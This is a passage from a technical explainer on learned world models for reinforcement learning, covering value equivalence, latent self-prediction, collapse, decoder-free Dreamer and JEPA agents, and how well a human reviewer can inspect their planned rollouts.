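*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's loss and several related ones are not calibrated for stochastic models, which assign probabilities to several possible next states. This means that minimising such a loss can select a model or value function that is wrong by the standard the loss stands in for, such as correct expected values. The losses are calibrated for deterministic models, which predict a single next state, even when the environment is random. The original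 MuZero is unaffected because its model is deterministic, but a 2022 extension of MuZero to chance events uses a stochastic model without correcting the loss.

The problem occurs because these losses compare one randomly drawn prediction with one real outcome. The average squared difference includes the variance of the predictions, so these losses penalize a model for spreading its predictions over several outcomes, even if the spread is correct.

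Suppose an inspector at the door deducts 6 points if the vase is broken, and the direct route breaks it 30% of the time. The state one step from the door is now worth 10 with the vase whole and 4 with it broken, so its correct average value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A model with the right probabilities samples a prediction that differs from the real outcome 42% of the time. Each mismatch adds 6² = 36 to the loss, so its average loss is 15.12. A model that always predicts a whole vase is wrong only 30% of the time and has an average loss of 10.8. If these are the only two states available, training favours the model that never predicts breakage. That model values the state at 10 instead of 8.2, even though the reward includes a penalty for breaking the vase.

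Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing at least two predictions and subtracting their estimated variance. They find a similar bias in how MuZero's loss trains the value function. This bias persists even with a perfect stochastic model, so they recommend training values separately with a standard method.

In small, randomly generated environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was almost deterministic. In simulated robot control, correcting a MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance with a humanoid and made less difference with a dog-like robot. For the dog, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator has no randomness. This gives designers a reason to use stochastic models.

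A deterministic model can leave out the accident in a different way. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, there is always a single next state whose value equals the average over the possible next states. For the robot, that state would be worth 8.2, and one candidate is a state in which the vase is intact and the robot is almost two steps further from the door. The model could therefore predict a slightly slower delivery in place of a 30% chance of a broken vase and still give the step the correct value.

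### What a model still has to keep

A value-equivalent model can leave out the vase, but it doesn't have to, because the true model, which includes the vase, belongs to every class of value-equivalent models. A small network may have to drop some details, whereas a large one might keep many that it doesn't need, so we need experiments to find out what a trained network keeps. Experiments with decoders suggest that MuZero's models keep more than the theory requires, and other tests show that they aren't fully value equivalent.

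Letcher and colleagues examine the opposite possibility, that an agent's values are enough to reveal how its world works. They study agents without an explicit world model and search for the transition probabilities that best fit the agent's value estimates. They prove that in a finite, deterministic world with exact estimates, a single "generic" goal is enough to identify the true dynamics. A goal is generic if no two states have the same sum of reward and value. The delivery reward is not generic, because the state with the broken vase is worth as much as the state with the whole one. In a finite world with randomness, the agent needs at least as many goals as there are states.

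In practice, far fewer goals were sometimes enough. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four target positions, and the model they extracted was also accurate about variables that the rewards didn't directly use. It could be used to plan near-optimally for goals defined by the arm's speed. But speed determines where the arm will be next, so an agent rewarded for position benefits indirectly from tracking it. The same goes for any side effect that later affects the task. If pieces of the vase would block the robot's wheels on the way back, the model would have to predict them. A model can most easily omit side effects that make no difference to anything the robot does later.

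Designers can also make a consequence matter by including it in the reward. With the inspector at the door and a vase that always breaks, the direct route is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the detour is still worth 8.1. A model that leaves out the breakage still gives the direct route a value of 9, so it is no longer value equivalent. An accurate model has to keep some information about the broken vase until the robot meets the inspector. If the penalty came at the moment of breakage instead, the model could predict the penalty and then forget the vase. In either case, that information doesn't have to resemble a vase, as long as it leads to the right deduction.

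Moreover, the deduction only has to be right on average. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) give an example in which one of two actions leads to a total return anywhere between −2 and 2, with an average of 0. A proper value-equivalent model can predict a return of exactly 0 every time. If the other action is safe, a cautious planner should choose it, but the two look the same in the model. The paper proves that proper value equivalence guarantees the best plan only if the planner's goal depends on the average return alone. It proposes models that match the whole distribution of returns. Because such models are impractical to learn exactly, it also proposes a version that matches chosen statistics of the distribution. Without such a change, a model can treat a one-in-ten chance of losing 60 points as a certain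 loss of 6, and a reviewer who reads the predicted rewards would see a small, routine loss instead of a rare, large one.

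## How does a model learn by predicting its own latent states?

MuZero's loss has no term for the latent state itself, so any state that yields the right rewards, values and policies will do. Latent self-prediction adds a target for the state. When the real next observation arrives, the encoder turns it into a latent state too, and training reduces the difference between that state and the one the model predicted:

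$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\left\|f(z_t,a_t)-\text{enc}(o_{t+1})\right\|^2,\qquad z_t=\text{enc}(o_t)$$

Here $f$ is the learned dynamics, and the double bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. The loss needs no decoder because it compares two latent states. It measures exactly how faithful a one-step rollout is. Many models of this kind are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which LeCun proposed in 2022.

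Reconstruction has a fixed target, since training can't change what the camera recorded. In self-prediction the encoder supplies both the input and the target. Training can therefore lower the error by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict.

### Why a constant encoder would win

The easiest target is one that never changes. Suppose the encoder gives every observation the same vector $c$, and the dynamics always return $c$:

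$$\text{enc}(o)=c\ \text{ for every }o,\qquad f(c,a)=c\ \text{ for every }a$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\|c-c\|^2=0$$

In collapse, the model gives the same latent state to the robot at the door, the robot at the desk and the laptop on the floor. This minimizes the loss because every predicted state matches the encoded one, but the rollouts contain no information. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Bridging State and History Representations* that self-prediction must be combined with another condition, such as predicting the reward.

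An encoder can also drop one fact and keep the rest. Suppose one number in the latent state is 1 when the laptop is on the desk and 0 when it is on the floor, and that the laptop falls in 30% of passes for reasons the camera can't see. The best single prediction is 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. An encoder that leaves out the laptop's position avoids this error.

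Many systems make collapse less likely with a stop-gradient, written "sg". Training treats the target as fixed at each update, so it can move the prediction towards the target but not the reverse. Some systems instead compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The constant solution still has zero loss under both methods, so collapse remains possible.

Researchers don't fully understand why this works. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses a simplified version in which the encoder and the predictor are matrices. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the existing proof covers only linear encoders and a fixed policy, and it assumes the encoder learns more slowly than the dynamics model. Real agents use deep networks and change their policies as they learn, so their training usually includes something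 besides latent prediction, which affects what information the latent state keeps.

### Anchoring the state to rewards and values

TD-MPC2 combines self-prediction with two terms that resemble MuZero's. Hansen and colleagues train its encoder, dynamics, reward and value networks together on

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^{t}\Big(\left\|\hat z_{t+1}-\text{sg}(\text{enc}(o_{t+1}))\right\|^2+\text{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\text{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big)$$

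CE is cross-entropy, $\hat r_t$ and $\hat q_t$ are the predicted reward and value, and $\lambda$ makes later steps count for less. The value target $q_t$ is the real reward plus a discounted estimate of the value of what follows.

A constant encoder does badly here because it gives every situation the same latent state, and the model can make only one prediction from a given latent state and action. If a robot one second from the door has a value of 9 and a robot four seconds away has a value of 6, that prediction will be wrong for at least one of them. The encoder has to separate situations that differ in reward or value, but not situations that differ only in whether a laptop is on the desk or the floor.

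This protection depends on rewards that vary. If the robot earned points only at the door and had never reached it, every reward so far would be 0, and a constant encoder could satisfy all three terms. For tasks with camera images, TD-MPC2 also shifts the training images by small random amounts. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) describe such shifts as a common defence against collapse, but warn that they can remove small objects that matter for the task.

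Hansen and colleagues also trained one large agent on 80 tasks. Its encoder receives a vector identifying the task along with the observation, so the same room can have different latent states under different tasks. The latent state might include the laptop when the task is to tidy the desk but omit it when the task is to reach the door.

### Spreading the latent states out

LeWorldModel has no reward to anchor its states. Maes and colleagues instead add a term that penalises the encoder unless its outputs, taken over many observations, follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread in every direction:

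$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LeWM}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$Z$ is a batch of latent states, and $\lambda$ (0.1 by default) now sets the weight of the new term. Testing directly whether a cloud of points in 192 dimensions is Gaussian is difficult. SIGReg therefore projects the points onto 1,024 random directions, which gives each latent state one number per direction, and measures how far each direction's numbers are from a bell curve. The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies this by showing that two distributions that agree in every direction are identical. A constant encoder produces the same number for every state in a given direction, so SIGReg penalizes it. Maes and colleagues can therefore train everything together without a stop-gradient.

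The spread has to come from something in the observations, but SIGReg doesn't specify what. To test what LeWorldModel had kept, Maes and colleagues trained probes, small models that each estimate one physical quantity from the latent state. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, a linear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.986 with the block's true location and 0.902 with its angle. A small neural network raised these to 0.999 and 0.990. LeWorldModel was trained without reward, so nothing in its loss singled out the block. But the block is one of the few things in the scene that move, which makes this an easier test than one with a laptop in a cluttered room.

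LeWorldModel did worse than competing models on a simple task where an agent only moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that an environment with so little variety makes it hard for the latent states to fit a Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions.

### Dreamer without a decoder

DreamerV3 already contains a form of self-prediction. Part of its latent state is random, and the model predicts the distribution of this part once from memory and the last action, then again after the encoder has processed the new image. A term in the loss pulls the two distributions together. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) tested whether this term is enough without reconstruction. In Crafter, a simpler game similar to Minecraft, an agent trained with only this term and the predictions of reward and episode end scored 3.2%, against a published 14.5% for DreamerV3, so a decoder-free Dreamer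 needs a replacement for what the decoder contributed.

R2-Dreamer's replacement is redundancy reduction. At each time step, the encoder turns the image into an embedding $e_t$, and a linear layer maps the full latent state to a vector $k_t$ of the same length. Training looks at a large batch of time steps and calculates the correlation $C_{ij}$ between number $i$ of $k_t$ and number $j$ of $e_t$:

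$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each number in $k_t$ rises and falls with its counterpart in $e_t$. A collapsed encoder outputs constants, which can't do this, so its loss is high. The second sum, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises duplication. If two of the numbers both track the robot's position, each also correlates with the other's counterpart, and training pushes one of them to represent something else, which could be the laptop but could equally be the carpet.

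Morihira and colleagues argue that a model trained by reconstruction can also neglect a small object that the task depends on, because large areas such as the background dominate the pixel error. Training a decoder with the model therefore doesn't guarantee that the latent state includes the laptop's charging cable.

R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the current image. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) object in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* that a state can agree with the current image and still be useless for predicting the next one. Their NE-Dreamer uses the same correlation loss with a later target. A transformer (a network that can draw on a whole sequence) reads the states and actions up to time $t$ and predicts the encoder's embedding of the image at $t+1$. In navigation tasks that require memory, nearly all of the improvement disappeared when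 they moved the target back to the current step. The next-step target favours facts that affect what the camera will record, such as a laptop falling within view.

Dreamer-CDP also predicts the next embedding, but with a simpler loss that measures only the angle between the predicted and the real vector. To prevent collapse, Hauri and Zenke use a stop-gradient and let the predictor learn faster than the encoder, following the theory for linear encoders. The full agent scored 16.2% in Crafter. When they stopped the reward from influencing the latent states, the score fell only to 12.7%, so self-prediction shaped this agent's latent states more than the reward did.

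### Using an encoder that training can't change

The most direct way to avoid collapse is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan et al., 2024) uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trains only a model that predicts DINOv2's output for the next image. Training doesn't change the targets, so the model can lower its error only by predicting them better.

V-JEPA 2-AC applies the same method to a real robot arm. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained a predictor to fill in the latent states of the missing parts, using a stop-gradient and a slowly updated copy of the encoder to prevent collapse. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, paired with the arm's movements.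 The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers in total. The loss covers single-step predictions and a two-step rollout in which the model works from its own first prediction, which reduces the build-up of errors.

With a frozen encoder, what the latent state contains doesn't depend on the robot's reward or on how predictable things are in this particular room. If the encoder distinguishes a laptop on the desk from one on the floor, a predictor that misses the fall has a higher loss, though the difference may be small because the laptop takes up only a few squares of the grid. Random falls are also a problem. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that these models are deterministic. Under a squared error, the best single prediction is the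 average of the two outcomes, which may look like neither.

The encoder may also have dropped the relevant detail long before the model trains on robot video, and that training will not restore it. Assran and colleagues count it as an advantage that their encoder captures predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignores unpredictable ones, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

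### Planning by reward or towards a picture

TD-MPC2 scores each candidate plan as described in the first section, by adding up predicted rewards and a final value. It searches much as PlaNet does, but draws some candidates from its policy network and starts each new search from the previous plan, moved forward one step.

The joint-embedding models have no reward or value to add up, so they all plan towards a picture of the goal, as LeWorldModel does. With $o_g$ for that picture, the planner solves

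$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\ \left\|\hat z_H-\text{enc}(o_g)\right\|^2$$

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM use this squared distance, while V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences. All three also search by sampling and refining. Terver and colleagues note that the score could also include the intermediate states, although their planner, too, uses only the last one.

A goal picture that shows the laptop safely on the desk may not keep it there. Suppose the latent state is the robot's distance from the door and the laptop's height, both in metres, and the desk is 0.7 metres high. The goal is then (0, 0.7). Within the planning horizon, the direct route reaches the door but leaves the laptop on the floor, at (0, 0), a squared distance of 0.49 from the goal. The detour keeps the laptop on the desk but stops a metre short of the door, at (1, 0.7), a squared distance of 1, so the planner takes the direct route.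 In a real latent state nobody chose the units, so nobody knows how much progress towards the door would outweigh leaving the laptop on the floor.

The table lists what a person could read before each agent acts, if nobody has trained a decoder for it.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | What a person could read beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Highest total of predicted rewards and final value | The actions, a reward for each step and a final value |
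| R2-Dreamer, NE-Dreamer, Dreamer-CDP | An actor network trained on imagined rollouts | No plan. Running the actor and the model forward would give actions, rewards and values |
| LeWorldModel, DINO-WM | Smallest distance to the encoded goal picture | The goal picture, the actions and one distance |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | The same, with extra pictures for longer tasks | The goal pictures, the gripper's planned movements and one distance |

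V-JEPA 2-AC comes closest to producing plans a person could review. Its actions are changes in the gripper's position, angle and opening, with each movement limited to about 13 centimetres, so a reviewer could draw the gripper's planned path through the room. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the model plans towards three images in turn: the object in the gripper for 4 steps, the object near its destination for the next 10, and the final arrangement for the last 4.

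People supplied these pictures, though they look like frames of a rollout. They show what the user wants to happen, and would look the same even if the model predicted that the arm would knock over a glass between the second picture and the third. None of the agents in the table can display the intermediate steps its model predicts.

### What self-prediction keeps and value equivalence can drop

The value-equivalent model in the previous section could predict that the vase survives the direct route when that route actually breaks it. Self-prediction penalises this mistake if the encoder represents the vase, because the predicted state then contains a whole vase and the encoded state a broken one. An encoder that ignores the vase incurs no such penalty. The robot's position is enough to predict its next position, the reward and the value, so all three terms of TD-MPC2's loss can be zero even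 if the model doesn't represent the vase.

Ni and colleagues prove a general version of this ranking. An encoder that supports predictions of the reward and the next observation also supports predictions of the reward and its own next latent state. An encoder that supports this second pair of predictions also supports the correct optimal values. Neither statement holds in reverse. In their classification, MuZero's encoder has to meet conditions on value and reward only. The encoders of EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, also have to support predictions of their own next latent state.

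The ranking assumes that the model predicts rewards. If it doesn't, self-prediction can lose information that a value-equivalent model would have to keep. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) discusses an experiment by Pendharkar in which a randomly changing visual cue determined which action earned a reward. The JEPA was trained without the reward, and the cue could barely be recovered from its latent states.

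Levy and colleagues show that self-prediction can keep a fact that is itself unpredictable, because that fact may help to predict another one. In their example, a traffic light is randomly red or green with equal probability at each step, and a cyclist's next move depends only on the light's current colour. Taken separately, the light's colour and the cyclist's move each provide 0 bits of information about their own future. Together they provide 1 bit about their joint future, because the light determines what the cyclist does next.

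They prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects features as a set. Among the sets $S$ that exactly fill the capacity of the latent state, it keeps one whose present values $Y_t(S)$ carry the most information about their own next values:

$$S^*\in\arg\max_{S}\ I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

$I$ is the mutual information, in bits in the example. In tests on simple artificial image sequences, where the latent states were too small to hold everything, an unpredictable feature did become easier to recover as it became more useful for predicting other features.

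The theory also accounts for some odd earlier results. One JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the score, which rarely changes, and suppressed information about the ball. In another experiment, a small fixed pattern added to the images took up most of the latent state. Anything that stays the same from one step to the next is easy to predict, so keeping it in the latent state adds little prediction error.

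By this reasoning, the latent state has a fair chance of including the laptop. The laptop lies still at almost every step, and when it does fall, the robot's movement explains why. Levy and colleagues suggest that models which receive the agent's actions favour the features those actions affect, which would include many side effects. But the latent state has limited space, and everything else in the room that stays put, including the carpet, would take up some of it. A set of features too large to fit can be left out, however predictable it is.

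Designers can influence which features the model keeps. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one part of the image, the model also kept more of a feature that was predictively linked to that part, and less of the unrelated features that competed for space. A designer who added a loss for reconstructing the laptop might therefore also preserve the charging cable, but lose some other object in the room that nobody had thought to list.

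## How much performance comes from dropping reconstruction?

The main argument against training with a decoder is that a latent state has limited capacity, and reconstructing the whole image fills much of it with details, such as carpets and walls, that don't matter to the task.

Suppose a robot has to find a key on the carpet, and the key covers 8 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. (The numbers are invented.) If the decoder leaves out the key and gets each of those 8 pixels wrong by 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the total squared error is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If it blurs the carpet and gets 3,000 pixels wrong by 0.05, the error is 3,000 × 0.0025 = 7.5. Training can therefore reduce the error almost four times as much by sharpening the carpet as by drawing the key.

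Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested an extreme case with artificial data. In each observation, two numbers gave a position that changed by exactly the chosen action, and another 100 were noise, redrawn at every step. An encoder trained by reconstruction captured the position only when the latent state was nearly as large as the observation. A second encoder was trained with a temporal loss, which favours latent states that follow predictably from the previous state and the action. With 100 numbers in the latent state, the second encoder's errors for the position and for the next latent state were about a hundred times smaller than the first's, but a decoder could recover very little of the observation from its latent state.

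A third encoder was trained on both losses. A decoder could reconstruct observations from its latent states nearly as well as from the first encoder's, but the error in predicting the next state was almost 50 times lower. In this experiment, adding a prediction loss was enough to fix the problem caused by training on reconstruction alone.

The capacity argument also implies that dropping reconstruction should help most when the background moves or the important object is tiny, and do little otherwise. A decoder can store an unchanging background in its own weights, but the latent state has to encode a moving one at every step.

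### Dreamer with and without reconstruction

Comparing DreamerV3 with TD-MPC2 is a poor test of the argument because the two agents differ in much more than the decoder. Comparing DreamerV3 with R2-Dreamer, NE-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP is a better test because these agents keep most of DreamerV3 and replace the reconstruction loss.

Designers of decoder-free world models used five main benchmarks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, simulated bodies have to walk, balance or reach for things. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a robot arm. DMC-Subtle adapts five Control Suite tasks to use very small objects. In the DMLab Rooms tasks, an agent has to find its way through 3D rooms and remember what it has seen. The fifth benchmark is Crafter, the Minecraft-like game.

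| Agent | Benchmark | Training runs | Result compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | Control Suite, 20 tasks | 5 | About equal |
| R2-Dreamer | Meta-World, 50 tasks | 5 | About equal |
| R2-Dreamer | DMC-Subtle, 5 tasks | 5 | Much better |
| NE-Dreamer | Control Suite, 20 tasks | 5 | Equal or slightly better |
| NE-Dreamer | DMLab Rooms, 4 tasks | 5 | Much better |
| Dreamer-CDP | Crafter | 7 | Score 16.2% against 14.5%, total reward 9.8 against 11.7 |

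The R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer papers plot their scores as curves, so the table gives only the direction of those results.

On ordinary control tasks, dropping reconstruction made almost no difference to performance. Morihira and colleagues ran R2-Dreamer in their own reproduction of DreamerV3's code but got DreamerV3's scores from the official code, so the two agents differed in code as well as in loss. Bredis and colleagues avoided this by running all the Dreamer-type agents in one codebase with 12 million parameters each, and still found that they performed about equally on the Control Suite. Scores there are already close to the maximum, though, so the benchmark might not reveal a modest advantage for either side.

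On Crafter, neither Dreamer-CDP nor DreamerV3 is clearly better. Dreamer-CDP had the higher score but collected less total reward. Hauri and Zenke compared their own runs with published figures for DreamerV3, and the difference in score was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The Crafter score gives extra weight to discovering new achievements, so an agent gains more from reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes than from raising the success rate of an old one from 90% to 100%.

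Performance depends heavily on what replaces reconstruction. In Crafter, the agent with no replacement scored 3.2%, and two earlier decoder-free variants scored higher but still did poorly. DreamerPro, which groups similar images and relies on randomly shifted copies of them, scored 4.7%. MuDreamer, which predicts the agent's actions and values, scored 7.3%. Finding losses that restored performance took several attempts.

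The gain in training time is more consistent. Morihira and colleagues timed a million steps of a walking task on a single graphics card. R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours, their reproduction of DreamerV3 took 7.0, and the highly optimised official version took 6.6. Removing the decoder cut training time by about a third. DreamerPro also has no decoder, but it took 10.4 hours because it processes several altered copies of each image. Removing the decoder doesn't speed up the finished agent, since DreamerV3 doesn't use its decoder when it acts.

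### Small objects, moving backgrounds and memory

In DMC-Subtle, Morihira and colleagues shrank the objects that matter for the task: a ball to one twelfth of its usual size, a pole to one twentieth of its width, and a jointed arm's target to one third of its size. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks, as the key example would suggest. When the researchers covered parts of the image to see what affected the arm's actions, R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the target, while the other agents' policies responded to a wider area.

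However, R2-Dreamer also outperformed TD-MPC2 and DreamerPro, which have no decoder either. Both rely on random image shifts, the defence against collapse that can remove small objects. Adding the same shifts to R2-Dreamer improved it slightly on the ordinary Control Suite but made it significantly worse on DMC-Subtle. An agent without a decoder can therefore still miss small objects. Morihira and colleagues designed the benchmark to expose this weakness, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The tiny objects all affected the reward, so an overseer can't tell from this experiment whether R2-Dreamer would keep track of a laptop that doesn't affect its reward.

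The results with moving backgrounds fit the capacity argument better than any others in these experiments. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) replaces the reconstruction term in a Dreamer-type model with a loss that ties the latent states and actions to small patches of future images. The new version only matched the original on the plain Control Suite, but it did significantly better with simple distractors or natural video in the background. Hauri and Zenke report a similar pattern for MuDreamer, which was comparable to Dreamer on the plain tasks and outperformed it with natural backgrounds. R2-Dreamer's designers have not yet tested it with moving backgrounds. Cameras in real workplaces record people and changing light, so this gain could matter more for physical robots than scores on plain benchmarks suggest.

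Memory tasks produced a large gain too, but the missing decoder doesn't explain it. NE-Dreamer reliably learned all four DMLab Rooms tasks and finished far ahead of DreamerV3, but it also finished far ahead of R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder either. Performance collapsed when Bredis and colleagues removed NE-Dreamer's transformer, and they credit the improvement to the transformer together with the next-step target. A fair test of the decoder's effect would add the same transformer and extra loss to DreamerV3 while keeping reconstruction, but they didn't include such an agent. They also leave open whether decoder-free agents can match agents that use reconstruction on tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

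### Why LeWorldModel plans so quickly

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and can be trained on one graphics card in a few hours. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. DINO-WM also plans without a decoder, so this speedup isn't evidence for dropping one.

LeWorldModel plans faster than DINO-WM because its latent state is smaller. For a task such as Push-T, the planner tries 300 action sequences, refines them over up to 30 rounds, and predicts 5 steps for each sequence, which requires up to 45,000 predicted states per plan. LeWorldModel represents each image with one vector, while DINO-WM uses about 200, so each DINO-WM prediction takes more computation. PLDM, another decoder-free model with a small latent state, plans about as fast as LeWorldModel.

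As in PlaNet, the search could run without a decoder. An operator who wanted to see only the winning plan would need to decode 5 images, while the search predicts 45,000 states.

The smaller model, LeWorldModel, also compares well on success rates. In Push-T it succeeded 96% of the time, against 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, averaged over three training runs. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm in a more complex 3D scene. When Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel and DINO-WM equal computation for planning, LeWorldModel did much better on both tasks.

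The most relevant comparison in the LeWorldModel paper adds a reconstruction loss to the model's training, which lowered its success rate in Push-T from 96% to 86%. The paper suggests that the loss made the model store visual details that are useless for control. Another of its results supports this explanation. Performance dropped when the latent state had fewer than about 184 numbers, and the standard version has 192, so it had little room for extra details. A larger latent state might have had space for both these details and the information needed for control.

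The drop of ten points is still weak evidence. The results with the decoder had a spread of 7.5 points, and other small changes lowered the success rate by similar amounts. Enlarging the network that predicts the next state lowered it to 87%, and doubling the dropout (the share of the network that training switches off at random) lowered it to 85%. LeWorldModel is evidently sensitive to its settings, and the standard settings suit the version without a decoder. Tuning the version with the decoder as carefully might recover some of the ten points.

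### A robot policy that learned better with a decoder

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, found the opposite effect. They trained a small policy to correct the output of π0.5, a large pretrained policy that they kept frozen. π0.5 receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's next 50 movements.

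The small policy trains in latent rollouts. π0.5 proposes 50 movements at the start, and the small policy corrects the first five. A world model based on LeWorldModel then predicts the next latent state, which the small policy uses to correct the next five movements, and so on. A separate network gives a reward of 1 if the predicted state looks like a completed task.

This world model has a decoder, but Tang and colleagues use it only during training, to make the latent states retain visual information. They acknowledge that its images may not be very accurate. On LIBERO Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, the small policy raised the success rate from 52.0% to 71.2%. When they removed the decoder and its loss from the world model's training, the policy improved less.

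Tang and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the result for LeWorldModel, because planning and policy learning may need different things from a latent state. Planning compares imagined outcomes with a goal, so it benefits from a compact state without distracting details. Policy learning involves learning which action suits each state and how valuable each state is, which may require more information about the objects and their surroundings.

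The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Dreamer variants. R2-Dreamer, NE-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP all learn policies from latent rollouts, and they do about as well as DreamerV3 or better on most measures. One difference is that their world models learn to predict rewards, which pushes the latent states to include whatever affects success. Tang and colleagues' world model has no reward in its loss, so it may rely partly on reconstruction to capture that information. Another possibility is that LIBERO's scenes, which contain several household objects, require more detail than the single block in Push-T. One comparison on one set of tasks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

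The same study shows how much computation an agent can save while keeping the decoder in training. Tang and colleagues compared their method with VLA-MBPO, which trains a robot policy inside a model that generates video.

| | VLA-MBPO | Tang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| World model's rollouts | Generated images | Latent states |
| World model training | 18 hours on four H100 cards | 12 hours on four RTX 5090 cards |
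| Policy training | 12 hours on four H100 cards | 1.5 hours on one RTX 5090 card |
| Success on LIBERO Long | 64.4% | 71.2% |

VLA-MBPO also updates the whole large policy, so not all of the saving comes from the world model. But Tang and colleagues trained their world model with reconstruction and still avoided generating images in every rollout. They also tried decoding each predicted state and passing the images to π0.5 to get new movements. The resulting policy was less successful, they think partly because of errors in the decoded images. A person reviewing the rollout would have to rely on the same images.

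### Better prediction with the decoder kept

Unlike LeWorldModel, video world models decode their predictions into images that anyone can watch, but they need a lot of computation and tend to go wrong in long rollouts. Most of them first train an encoder and a decoder by reconstruction, freeze both, and then learn to predict the next latent state. The encoder is therefore never trained to make those states easy to predict.

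Scardecchia and Yang changed the first stage. They took a pretrained encoder and decoder and trained them further on videos of robot arms, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$ is a temporal loss such as latent self-prediction. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\lambda = 0$ means reconstruction alone.

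The researchers first trained the versions until they reconstructed images equally well. Self-prediction then reduced the world model's pixel error by 14% on videos from unfamiliar robot setups and by about 10% at the end of long rollouts, but by only 3% on familiar setups. The self-predicting version also needed about 35 times as many training updates to reach the same image quality. With a fixed number of updates, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.7 cut the share of the latent state that a simple predictor couldn't explain from 21% to 7% but increased the reconstruction error by 54%, which is the trade-off that the capacity argument describes.

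They eased it by giving the decoder an earlier image along with the latent state. Most of a scene stays the same between frames, so the decoder can take the carpet from the earlier image and the latent state only has to describe what has changed. This lowered the reconstruction error by 17% to 25% at every value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the images were as accurate as those of an ordinary decoder trained on reconstruction alone, and the unpredictable share of the latent state was about half as large.

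The world model's error in predicting the next latent state was 80% lower than with the standard method when it used the new decoder and $\lambda$ was 0.7, with the same number of updates for every version. Image errors fell by 15% to 24% on unfamiliar setups and at the end of long rollouts. The world model also matched the standard version's final perceptual quality (a measure of how similar two images look) 7.6 times sooner, but matched its final pixel error only 1.2 times sooner.

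Latent prediction can therefore improve a great deal even if the model keeps its decoder. However, Scardecchia and Yang did not include a decoder-free model in their robot experiments and did not use their models to plan, so the results don't show that a model with a decoder could control a robot as well as LeWorldModel or with as little compute.

Scardecchia and Yang did test something close to rollout review. Three robot policies acted inside each world model on 17 tasks, and an AI model that can interpret images used the predicted frames to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. They compared these verdicts with the policies' success rates on real robots. The correlation was 0.51 for the standard method and 0.62 with self-prediction and the new decoder, a difference within the margin of error. When they cut the computation for each frame to a fifth, the standard method's correlation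 fell to 0.21, while the improved version's was 0.67. A decoder can supply useful images to an automated reviewer even with little computation per frame.

The decoded images could still mislead a human reviewer, though, because the decoder also uses an earlier frame. It relied on that frame more as Scardecchia and Yang gave more weight to predictability, and during a rollout the frame is the real image from the start of the sequence. If the latent state did not record that the laptop had fallen, the decoder might copy the laptop from that first image and show it still on the desk.

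## Can a decoder be added back, and what does it show?

Designers can add a decoder to a decoder-free model during training or afterwards. A joint decoder trains with the world model, and its errors also adjust the encoder and the dynamics. A post-hoc decoder trains later on a frozen world model, so the latent states don't change.

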